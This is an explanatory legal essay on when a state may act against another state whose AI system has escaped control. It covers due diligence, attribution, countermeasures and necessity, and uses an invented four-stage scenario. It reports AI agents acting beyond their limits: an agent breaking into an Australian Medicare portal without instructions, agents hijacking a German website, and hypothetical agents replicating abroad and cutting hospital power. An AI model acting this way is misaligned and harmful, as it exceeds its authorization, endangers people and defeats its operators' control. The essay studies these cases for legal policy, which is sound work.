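# Intervening against a state that lost control of its AI: international law and legitimacy

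## What would it mean to intervene against a state that lost control of its AI?

Under international law, each state governs its own territory and others are expected to stay out. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that escaped its operators' control could strain that arrangement if its computers were in one country and the harm occurred in another. The first country's government might be unable or unwilling to stop the system. Another state, with its own hospitals or power stations failing, might then want to stop it by hacking, bombing or sending soldiers. Whether it may do so depends mainly on the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that governs force between states, and on customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding. Lawyers have only begun to ask this question. In October, the blog post *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (Future of Citizenship, 2026) directly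 raised the question of how the law applies to force against a rogue AI.

### Loss of control inside one country

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer stop or contain what it does. Published definitions differ. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, describes situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The first definition leaves out the results because harm is a separate legal question, and a system that nobody can stop may do nothing worse than read other people's files.

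The severity of a loss of control still affects what other states may do about it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) draws twelve scenarios from 130 earlier works and sorts them by how much harm they cause and how hard they would be to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that American agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. Intervention is a practical question mostly in bounded cases. However, the economic threshold is a poor guide for lawyers because it measures economic loss to the United States, and a blackout that killed forty hospital patients in another country might not reach it.

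Loss of control is localized as long as the computers running the system and the people responsible for it are all on the territory of one state, the origin state, even if the harm occurs elsewhere. For example, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, using other software) may run entirely in one city and log in to a server on another continent. Loss of control is no longer localized once the agent has copied itself onto machines abroad and can continue operating from there. The two situations may look much the same to outside observers for a while.

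Other states have a reason to act early. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three drastic responses to a system already distributed around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI built to fight the rogue system. Cutting the power to one building seems far less disruptive. But early action might also fail. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

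Some governments already plan for a loss of control over AI. In a safety framework of September 2024, China's cyberspace regulator described a future AI that obtains outside resources and replicates itself, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* recounts. In September 2026, the country's state security minister wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to Chinese critical infrastructure. Rivalry no doubt influenced that warning, but the warning still shows a government treating AI developed abroad as a matter for its own security.

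### An invented example in four stages

In this invented case, State A is the origin state and State B is the threatened state. They are at peace, both belong to the United Nations, and no treaty on AI binds them. The computers that run the agents stay in A throughout.

- Stage 1: Agents run by a private laboratory in A enter computers in B. Nobody ordered them to, and they do no damage.
- Stage 2: The agents cut power to hospitals in B. Forty people die. The laboratory tries to stop the agents and cannot.
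- Stage 3: Intelligence points to a far larger attack within days. B asks to send inspectors, and A refuses.
- Stage 4: The agents have compromised A's ministries. Two officials each claim to speak for A's government, and they want different things from B.

Something close to stage 1 has happened. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists incidents, including one in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions. She observes that such incidents have so far involved companies, or companies and governments, but not relations between states.

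It is debatable whether anyone had lost control in these cases. *The 'War Games' Problem*, written by a law scholar in Homeland Security News Wire, objects to the talk of agents "going rogue" because it suggests that the companies could have done little about them. The article argues that developers who set no limits on their software should expect it to try everything that serves its goal. This is a fair point about blame, but it is less relevant to control, which depends on whether the people in charge can stop the agents once they try. According to the companies' disclosures, they could, though they sometimes took a long time to notice what the agents were doing. On a strict reading, then, stage 1 is a warning and loss of control begins at stage 2.

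No escaped system is known to have killed anyone. Autonomous drones have killed people in Ukraine, striking soldiers near Bakhmut and, in July 2026, three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). But people launched those drones as weapons in a war, so they are not a precedent for stage 2. Nothing that happened in 2026 corresponds to stages 3 or 4.

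### What B could do

B's mildest option is to offer help, such as engineers or its own records of the intrusion. Next, it can demand to know which model is involved, which machines it is on, and what the laboratory has tried. States have few established procedures even for this. In September 2026 the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" through which it and China could warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as UN News reported in *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*.

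The third measure is sanctions. B could stop selling chips to A, freeze bank accounts or close its airports to A's airlines. The fourth is remote disabling, in which B's operators break into the data centre over the network and shut down or wipe the machines. The fifth is a missile or air strike on the data centre or its power supply. The sixth and most coercive is sending in troops to take the site and switch the computers off by hand. Troops may destroy less than a missile would, but they replace A's authority over the site for as long as they stay.

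Some published proposals include strikes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, would allow "narrowly targeted airstrikes" as a last resort after diplomacy has failed, and would have them stop once the threat is gone. The strikes would target projects to build AI far more capable than humans. State A's laboratory may not have been building such AI, and A has signed no such treaty.

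The six measures are ordered by how much pressure they put on A, not by how well they would work on the agents. Sanctions work by changing a government's behaviour. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary who weighs consequences, and that sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect on a capable AI outside human control. At stage 2, if A is already doing everything it can, sanctions would do little except add hardship. At stage 3 they have a purpose, because A is refusing something it has the power to grant.

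### The rules B would have to get past

No general treaty covers what states may do about an AI that has escaped another state's control, so the ordinary rules apply. According to Opinio Juris' *International Law for a Fragile World* (2026), law built around the conduct of actors is hard to apply when harm arises from the behaviour of systems. Alpert, in *US v China*, drew a similar lesson from the Australian case, which raised the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them. The difficulty is almost entirely in deciding what B, the intervening state, may hold A, the state that lost control, responsible for. B's hackers, pilots and soldiers act on B's orders, so the law on intervention applies to them without adjustment. The prohibitions on B's actions are therefore clear, but B has to rely on justifications whose application to A is uncertain.

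The first question is whether an intervention would violate the state's sovereignty. Under Article 2(1) of its Charter, the United Nations is based on the sovereign equality of its members. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a restatement by legal experts of the law on cyber operations, gives two ways to violate sovereignty, and van Benthem adopts both: infringing a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or usurping inherently governmental functions. Troops who seized a data centre would plainly do the first, and if they then policed the district they would also do the second. The law is less settled for remote operations. The United Kingdom, for example, has denied that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break.

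The rule of non-intervention prohibits only some kinds of involvement in another state's affairs. The leading statement of the rule is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. Nicaragua had sued the United States over, among other things, its support for the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court held that no state may intervene, directly or indirectly, in the internal or external affairs of another. An act breaks this rule if it uses coercion and bears on matters the other state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system. Offering engineers is not coercive, and neither is demanding information, unless a threat comes with the demand. Economic pressure is harder to classify, but the Court declined to find that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua breached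 the rule.

A state's freedom to govern its territory has never included a freedom to let others come to harm from it. So although how A regulates its laboratories seems to be a matter for A to decide, that is less certain after forty deaths in B.

The ban on force covers graver conduct than the rule of non-intervention. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Nicaragua judgment distinguishes between grades of conduct. The Court found that funding the contras was intervention but not in itself a use of force, while arming and training them was a use of force. Even so, supplying rebels with weapons was not an "armed attack", a term the Court kept for the gravest forms of force, such as sending regular troops across a border. This last distinction matters to B because only an armed attack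 gives rise to the right of self-defence.

Striking A's territory or sending in troops against its will is a use of force on any ordinary reading. Whether remote disabling is one depends on its effects. International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) reports that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge cyber operations mainly by their consequences, and ask whether these resemble the results of a conventional attack, such as death, physical destruction or severe disruption of critical infrastructure. Few such statements require proof that anyone intended the harm. If B wipes the agents from a rack of servers, that is probably not a use of force. If the same operation brings down the grid of A's capital, it probably is. Under the same test, the deaths and the blackout at stage 2 count as effects of what the agents did,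 whether or not anyone intended them, but the test does not settle whose act they were.

The Charter allows two exceptions to the ban. Under Article 42, the Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for peace, may take military action if it considers that milder steps such as sanctions would be inadequate or have proved so. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs, until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. B would have to justify a strike under one of these exceptions, and a sincere belief that the agents were dangerous would not be enough by itself.

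### Consent

A third route to lawful force is the consent of the target state's government. It is not among the Charter's exceptions because force used with consent does not fall under the prohibition in the first place. If A's government asks B to bomb the data centre, B is not using force against A in the sense of Article 2(4), nor is it violating A's sovereignty. In the Nicaragua case, the Court took it as settled that a state may intervene at the request of another state's government, but refused to extend this to requests from the opposition, reasoning that little would then be left of the principle of non-intervention.

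Consent covers only what the government agreed to. A may let B's engineers into one building but not the next, or admit them for a week and then tell them to leave. A can consent to any measure on the list, including the entry of troops, so consent is potentially the widest of the legal grounds. But it requires a government able to give it, which A no longer has at stage 4.

### Lawful and legitimate

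An intervention is lawful if it fits one of these grounds, and legitimate if it is morally and politically justified. It can be legitimate without being lawful, as many people thought NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo was in 1999. Suppose that at stage 3 a veto blocks the Security Council, and B destroys an empty data centre at night, preventing the larger attack. Many lawyers would call that unlawful, though many of them might be glad B had done it. An intervention can also be lawful without being legitimate. A's government could validly invite a powerful neighbour whose troops shut down the agents and then stay for years, with A's government repeatedly renewing its consent. That may be lawful between the two states, but A's citizens could still have good reason to object.

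B's motives do not determine whether its intervention is legitimate, because other states must live with the precedent it sets. Jon Truby thinks that fragmented national reactions to an escaped AI would be dangerous, according to the Centre for International Law, NUS, which summarizes his argument in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. He wants a UN-backed framework with agreed warning signs, triggers and shutdown measures, and a single authorized channel for communication and containment. Such triggers do not exist yet. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold even for when an incident should set off an emergency response, so at stage 2 or 3 B would be judging for itself whether A had lost control, and A could deny it.

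## What does a state owe others when an AI escapes control on its territory?

A state is responsible under international law only if some conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, as Verfassungsblog (2024) explains, so the forty deaths in B do not by themselves show that A broke the law. This rule is set out in the leading text on state responsibility, the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but most of them reflect customary law. B can try to show that the agents' attack was A's own act, or that A neglected a duty of its own, such as preventing the attack or warning of it. If B succeeds, A must end the breach and make full reparation. B may also try to make A comply through countermeasures,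 which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful.

### Whose act was it?

The ILC's articles attribute the conduct of people and institutions to states. An AI agent is neither, so legal attribution depends on who operates it. Technical evidence may prove that the intrusion came from a data centre in A, but it does not settle whether A's government is responsible. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Partnership on AI essay in Just Security, correctly holds that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state, but a state can still be responsible for the conduct of the people who run them.

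Suppose A's army had been running the agents. Article 4 treats the conduct of every state organ, including the armed forces, as the state's own. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, argues that a state is responsible for a malfunctioning autonomous weapon it fielded, just as it would be for any other faulty weapon. Under Article 7, a state also answers for organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The ILC had human officers in mind, but Marques, writing on the International Law Blog, reaches a similar result for AI through foreseeability. He argues that a state that deploys an AI cyber capability without adequate testing or supervision should answer for the capability's predictable misbehaviour, and that only very sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation by outsiders might break the chain of causation. A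 would therefore probably be responsible even if nobody in the army had ordered the attack.

The outcome is harder to predict if the army had hired a company. Article 5 covers companies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, as long as they are acting in that capacity. The ILC's commentary cites private firms that guard prisons. A firm might qualify if A's law authorizes it to defend government networks and gives it powers to enter other people's machines, but a firm that only sells the army software would not.

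B could then turn to Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has read "control" narrowly. In the Nicaragua case, it did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, despite American support for the contras, because American officials lacked effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. If A had paid a company to patrol A's own networks with agents, and those agents shut down hospitals in B, the attack would be well outside the company's instructions.

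The laboratory in the example is private and took no orders from the government, so none of these articles applies. A subsidy or an operating licence would not change this. That leaves Article 11, under which private conduct becomes a state's act if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. In the standard precedent, *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), the ICJ did not treat the militants' initial seizure of the American embassy as Iran's act. The occupation became Iran's act once Iran's leaders had endorsed it and decided to continue it. State A would have to go about that far, for example by forbidding the laboratory to shut down the agents because the blackout was useful. Refusing inspectors at stage 3 is not enough, since A may only be protecting its military secrets.

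### The duty to prevent harm

Even if the attack was not A's act, A had a duty of due diligence. A state must take reasonable steps to stop others from using its territory to harm other states, but it does not have to succeed. Lawyers usually trace this duty to two cases, which differ on a point that matters a great deal for AI.

*Trail Smelter* was an arbitration between the United States and Canada that ended in 1941. Sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The tribunal held that no state may permit its territory to be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. It ordered Canada to pay compensation and imposed controls on how the smelter operated. The award is a weaker precedent than its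 fame suggests, because Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for whatever damage the tribunal found.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors, although the Court could not establish who had laid them. It reasoned that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Albania denied knowing about the mines. The Court refused to infer knowledge merely from Albania's control of its territory, but it allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence because the direct evidence was in Albania's hands. It concluded that Albania must have known, since Albania kept a close watch on that coast and its lookouts could hardly have missed the minelaying.

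The word "knowingly" is a problem for B. An agent misbehaving inside a data centre can't be seen the way a minelayer can be seen from the shore, and A's government might first hear of it from news reports. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 treats it as enough that a state should have known of a harmful operation, but rejects any general duty to monitor networks. On that view, A owes B nothing at stage 1 until somebody tells A what is happening. B can solve this part of the problem by sending A its evidence, preferably in writing.

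The line of cases that began with *Trail Smelter* imposes duties earlier, once there is a risk. The ICJ's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) confirmed a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment and called the standard of diligence stringent. States must regulate private companies, assess risks, use the best available science and take a precautionary approach where it is uncertain. Under that standard, A could have been at fault before the first agent escaped, if it let the laboratory train powerful agents without containment rules. But the opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, and it is unclear whether a court would extend it to harm done through computers.

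In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI, even though scientists do not agree on whether it could cause human extinction. This would be an ambitious extension of the law. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the content of the principle, and a blackout in some hospitals is far from extinction. If they are right, the argument would mostly help B on the question of knowledge, because A could not excuse its inaction by pointing to disagreement among experts.

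States also disagree over whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands say it does. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule. Just Security says only that international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care on states that allow the development and deployment of AI agents on their territory, and that qualification seems about right.

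A state's duty is limited by its capacity to act. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the ICJ declined to find that Zaire had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels in its borderlands, noting that neither Zaire nor Uganda had been able to stop them. The climate opinion likewise requires more of states with greater means. A state that hosts an advanced AI laboratory can rarely claim that it lacks the means to act, and it can usually order a power company to cut off a building. If no minister has that authority under A's law, A still has no excuse, because a state cannot rely on its domestic law to justify a breach of international law.

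A government also needs information to act. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two(ish) Weeks in Review* (2026) summarizes an argument by Cedric Pfeiler about autonomous ships. The state whose flag a ship flies must exercise effective control over it, but the operational data may be on servers in another country whose laws restrict access. Pfeiler concludes that flag states must make agreements with the countries that have jurisdiction over the servers. A's position is easier because the laboratory's computers are on its own soil, but it still needs a legal right to see the laboratory's logs. A government that never gave itself that right has a weak claim to have done what it reasonably could.

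At stage 2, much depends on whether A used the powers it had or should have had. If it did and the agents kept going, A has met its obligation, and no state would be in breach despite B's forty deaths.

### The duty to warn

The Court in *Corfu Channel* also held that Albania should have notified shipping of the minefield and warned the British ships as they approached. This provides some basis in customary law for a duty to warn other states about a known danger on one's territory, though the case concerned mines in a strait that ships had a right to use.

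A treaty requires states to warn each other of nuclear accidents. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced nothing until 28 April, after Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Five months later, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. If an accident may cause a radioactive release that matters for safety in another country, the state where it happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith". It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then share what others need to limit the damage. The treaty also covers accidents at private facilities. Each party must name a point of contact available around the clock.

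No such treaty covers AI, and the notification mechanism that the United States proposed to China in September 2026 would bind only those two countries. Copying the nuclear convention would not be enough. Radiation sets off detectors in neighbouring countries even if the government does not admit to the accident, but an intrusion by an AI agent can go unnoticed for months, and the company that runs the agent may be the first to find out. A treaty would therefore need to require states to make their laboratories report to them, because a government cannot warn others about an incident it does not know about.

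Without a treaty, B could cite a second set of ILC articles from 2001, on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. They call on a state to notify others of an emergency without delay, but they cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. Deaths in a hospital that lost power might count, even if data sent over a network caused the outage, but stolen files probably would not. Whatever its exact legal basis, a warning is the hardest thing for A to justify withholding, because it takes little effort and A can give it even after losing every means of stopping the agents.

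### Could A plead force majeure?

State A might reply that events overwhelmed it. Article 23 of the ILC's articles on state responsibility excuses a breach that is due to force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. The plea fails if performance was only difficult, if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, or if the state assumed the risk of it.

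Albader argues that the plea must always fail when autonomous weapons violate the laws of war. She says malfunctions are foreseeable because states have already seen them happen, as in 2007, when a semiautonomous weapon killed and wounded several South African soldiers. She also says they are not beyond the state's control, because the state chose to deploy the weapon. She accepts that a state might find it impossible to perform its obligations if hijackers took over a weapon and the army could not get it back, but she argues that the state assumed that risk by deploying it. She compares this to the treaty on damage by space objects, which makes the launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground.

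The last step is the least convincing. The ILC's commentary requires the assumption of risk to be unequivocal and directed towards those to whom the state owes the obligation, and an army that deploys a weapon promises nothing to its victims. The space treaty may even weaken her argument, because states would not have needed to agree to absolute liability if launching a rocket already implied it. The earlier steps could still support her conclusion for weapons.

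If a civilian laboratory, rather than A, deployed the agents, A needs an excuse only for its own breach of due diligence, which never required more than A could reasonably do. The plea therefore adds little, because either A did everything it could and committed no breach, or it could have done more and can hardly claim that performance was impossible.

The nearest precedent in Albader's article comes from the Cuban insurrection of 1895, after which an American claims commission took as the general rule that a government is not responsible for what insurgents do to foreigners once the insurrection is beyond its control. A could argue that it is likewise not responsible for what the agents do, but it would still have to explain how it lost control of them, and after the incidents of 2026 few governments could call such an escape unforeseen. A failure to warn B would be even harder to excuse,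 unless the agents had disabled A's communications, which is conceivable at stage 4.

### The Medicare breach

The best real test case for these rules so far is the intrusion into an Australian government website in June 2026, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Canberra). It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

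OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the Australian government 30 days later, on 10 September. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 84 days from the first access to the warning. The warning went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff noticed it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. The nuclear convention's points of contact are meant to prevent such delays.

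OpenAI is a private company, and according to the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, there is no suggestion that Washington or OpenAI ordered the intrusion. The intrusion was therefore not an American act under any of the ILC's articles. A separate question is whether a government would have violated Australia's sovereignty if its own agent had done the same thing by accident. In her EJIL: Talk! post, Van Benthem considers an AI that a state uses for defence and that mounts an operation against another state without the knowledge of the people deploying it. She asks whether the obligation to respect sovereignty contains any element of intent.

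On balance, a state can probably violate another state's sovereignty by accident. Under the ILC's commentary, the default is that only a state's act counts, not its intent, unless the particular rule requires a certain state of mind. The Tallinn Manual lists two ways to violate sovereignty and mentions purpose in neither, although "usurping" governmental functions sounds deliberate. Marques adds a practical reason not to require intent, since with opaque AI systems there may be no evidence of what anyone intended. The drawback is that any stray government malware might then put a state in breach. The rule against intervention is different because it requires coercion, and it is hard to coerce a government unintentionally.

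In the Australian case, intent may have been less of an obstacle than states' disagreement about whether access alone violates sovereignty. The agent read files and left one behind, apparently without damaging anything. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, explains the disagreement as a trade-off in which a strict rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but also restricts its own operations abroad.

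In the German incident that van Benthem mentions, a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in the spring of 2026 and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. If the site was private, the agents did not interfere with any governmental function. But they took over a machine instead of only looking inside it, which is more intrusive, so if the server was in Germany, there is a better argument that they infringed Germany's territorial integrity. That would still not give Germany a claim against the United States, because the agents belonged to a company.

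The United States probably owed Australia nothing for the Medicare intrusion on 18 June. Australia's published position, from 2019, is that a state should take reasonable steps if it is aware of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory and is able to end it. There is no sign that American officials knew about the intrusion at the time, and it is doubtful whether a private agent's hack is an "internationally wrongful act". Australia could argue instead that Washington should have regulated OpenAI beforehand, but access to general health statistics is not the kind of significant harm that the preventive duty addresses. OpenAI was at fault for its 30 days of silence, but a company does not owe other states the duties that governments do. The answer may be different for the next incident, because American laboratories have since disclosed a string of break-ins. If an agent cut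 the power to an Australian hospital in 2027, Washington could no longer say that it had no reason to expect anything like it.

The public dispute has been between the Australian government and the company. The coverage mentions no Australian claim against the United States and no American statement on what it owed. Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised "legal consequences" in September. There have been few so far. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also quotes the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, as saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

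Australia is changing its own law instead. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologized to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review, whose findings it did not publish. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the recommendations include considering mandatory reports of AI incidents within a fixed time and options for an offence of "failure to prevent" harm. The government plans to legislate in 2027. An Australian statute cannot oblige the United States to warn anyone,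 but if many states adopt similar rules, a government that hosts AI laboratories without them will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable steps.

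## What may other states do without using force?

B needs no legal justification for acts that are unfriendly but lawful, which lawyers call retorsion. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) gives as examples the Obama administration's expulsion of Russian diplomats over interference in the 2016 election and the European Union's first sanctions on hackers, in 2020. B could likewise stop selling chips to A at any stage, unless a treaty between them forbids it. But retorsion won't stop agents that are already running. To stop them without A's consent, B would have to break into computers on A's territory, which may be unlawful even if it doesn't count as force.

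### Staying below the threshold of force

B's operators could cut off the agents' access and end their processes. They could also encrypt or erase the disks, or sabotage the cooling until the processors burn out. Only sabotaging the cooling clearly resembles an attack with a weapon. The best-known precedent for physical damage by software is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly built to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, it ran without live human control and damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force, but no state has said so, as the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* points out. That analysis of sabotage against Chinese AI research concludes that the vast majority of cyber operations, including many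 that disrupt their targets, fall below the use-of-force threshold.

Wiping the agents should therefore stay below the threshold unless something vital runs on the same machines, which is hard to check from abroad. A commercial data centre rents computers to many customers, so B might shut down a hospital's systems in A by mistake.

B might want software that strikes back automatically, because the agents act faster than its officials can. The Australian Army Research Centre warns that such software would have to make complex legal and factual assessments, and that errors could escalate a conflict.

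A's sovereignty is probably a greater obstacle for B than the rule of non-intervention. The Lieber Institute's analysis emphasizes the intended outcome of a cyber operation, and B intends to stop the agents, not to dictate A's technology policy.

### The split over sovereignty

Since a 2018 speech by Jeremy Wright, then its attorney general, the United Kingdom has denied that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, found no other state that had publicly taken this position, although a senior American defence lawyer had expressed some sympathy for it. On the British view, B could shut down the agents without special justification, as long as it used no force and did not coerce A.

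The African Union takes nearly the opposite view. Kurosaki reports that its common position, issued on behalf of 55 states, is that any unauthorized access by a state to computer infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful. He attributes the same view to France. On this view, B would violate A's sovereignty by logging in to see what the agents were doing.

Most Western states, and Japan, accept sovereignty as a binding rule but look for physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with governmental functions before they call a cyber operation a violation. Schmitt reports a prevailing view that an operation qualifies if it causes a permanent loss of functionality or requires the owner to repair or replace components. He cites the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which affected 35,000 computers and required hard drives to be replaced. Ending the agents' processes would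 cause no comparable damage. Erasing disks is harder to classify because the machines will work again once the laboratory reinstalls its software.

Even a shutdown that damages nothing could interfere with a governmental function. Schmitt considers a police tool that breaks into criminals' computers abroad and disables them. He concludes that using it without consent usurps the other state's authority, because only that state may enforce the law on its territory or permit others to. Switching off a private laboratory's agents looks similar. Even if B argued that it was protecting its hospitals rather than policing A's companies, it would still be doing something that A's authorities would normally order.

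Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strict view, partly because governments now want legal protection for their own AI systems. He may be right about what states say, but Japan is preparing to do openly what the strict view forbids. Its Active Cyberdefense Law of 2025 allows the police to infiltrate and neutralize hostile servers before an attack begins, according to The Record. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* explains that the law covers servers abroad and allows the military to disable them too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Japan’s New Active Cyber Defense Law* adds that officials may do this only under oversight and when necessary to prevent or limit serious incidents.

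A Japanese statute cannot make an intrusion lawful under international law, but it may influence custom. Kurosaki argues that China and Russia do not weaken the rule of sovereignty by hacking others, since they deny doing it and claim no right to. Japan, by contrast, has announced its policy in a law. If it disables foreign servers and claims that this violates nobody's sovereignty, that will count against the strict view. If it relies on an excuse, it will have conceded that the rule exists.

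### Countermeasures and their conditions

If remote disabling does violate A's sovereignty, B may be able to justify it as a countermeasure. Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's text on state responsibility set the conditions. Most importantly, A must have breached an obligation to B. B may then act only to make A comply, not to punish it. B must first call on A to fulfil its obligations, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent measures without notice to preserve its rights. Schmitt finds that the states that have addressed this oppose giving notice where it would reveal secret capabilities or let the target prepare.

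The effects on A must be proportionate to the injury to B. B must, as far as possible, choose a measure that allows it to resume its own obligations later, and must end the measure once A complies. B may not threaten or use force or violate fundamental human rights. Article 54 leaves open whether other states may take countermeasures on B's behalf. Estonia says they may, and France disagrees. The question matters a great deal if B lacks skilled hackers of its own.

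If A's government could cut the power to the data centre at stage 2 but refuses, it has probably breached its duty of due diligence. B could respond by suspending the landing rights that a treaty gives A's airlines and restoring them once A acts. B might also disable the agents itself. Schmitt accepts that a state may sometimes act against private hackers in this way if the state they operate from has neglected its duty. This stretches the idea of a countermeasure somewhat, because countermeasures are meant to pressure a state into meeting its obligations, and here B would be doing A's job for it. Still, deleting the agents ends the situation that A was obliged to end. To keep the measure reversible, B could encrypt the disks instead of erasing them and give A the key afterwards.

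Proportionality may prevent B from taking the measures that would end the attack. Arimatsu and Schmitt explain that B's response must be proportionate to the harm it has suffered, not to what it would take to stop the attack. After forty deaths, B has considerable latitude. But at stage 1, when the agents have done no damage, B could hardly justify shutting down a data centre that thousands of businesses use.

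B also acts at its own risk. If A was in fact doing all it could, B's intrusion was itself a breach, even if B made an honest mistake. Some of the Tallinn Manual's experts would have excused a reasonable error, but most would not. The majority's view is better, since otherwise A would have to bear the consequences of B's error.

B therefore may not take countermeasures if A did nothing wrong. Arimatsu and Schmitt describe almost exactly this case, in which private hackers attack from a state that can do nothing to stop them. Because that state has breached no duty, the victim may not take countermeasures against it. Nor may B take them at stage 2 if A's government is doing everything it reasonably can. If the few states that deny any duty of due diligence in cyberspace are right, B could not take countermeasures even if A were negligent.

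### The plea of necessity

Necessity does not depend on any fault by A, and B could plead it without knowing who was behind the attack. Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity if breaching an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. (Necessity as a limit on self-defence is a separate rule.) The conditions are strict because the plea can be used against an innocent state. States have abused it, as Germany did to justify occupying Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914.

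The leading case on necessity is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its part of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, saying the project threatened the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The ICJ confirmed that customary law recognizes the plea and accepted that Hungary's environmental concerns related to an essential interest. But it found that the dangers were still uncertain in 1989, that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, and that Hungary had helped bring about the situation. The Court also held that the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether its conditions are met.

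B could easily show an essential interest at stage 2. The Netherlands has named the electricity grid as an example, and Germany says that protecting citizens from serious physical harm always qualifies. Arimatsu and Schmitt note that a government can't establish an essential interest merely by labelling something critical infrastructure. At stage 1, B could show one only if the agents had entered something like a power station's controls, because B has no essential interest in keeping every office computer free of intruders.

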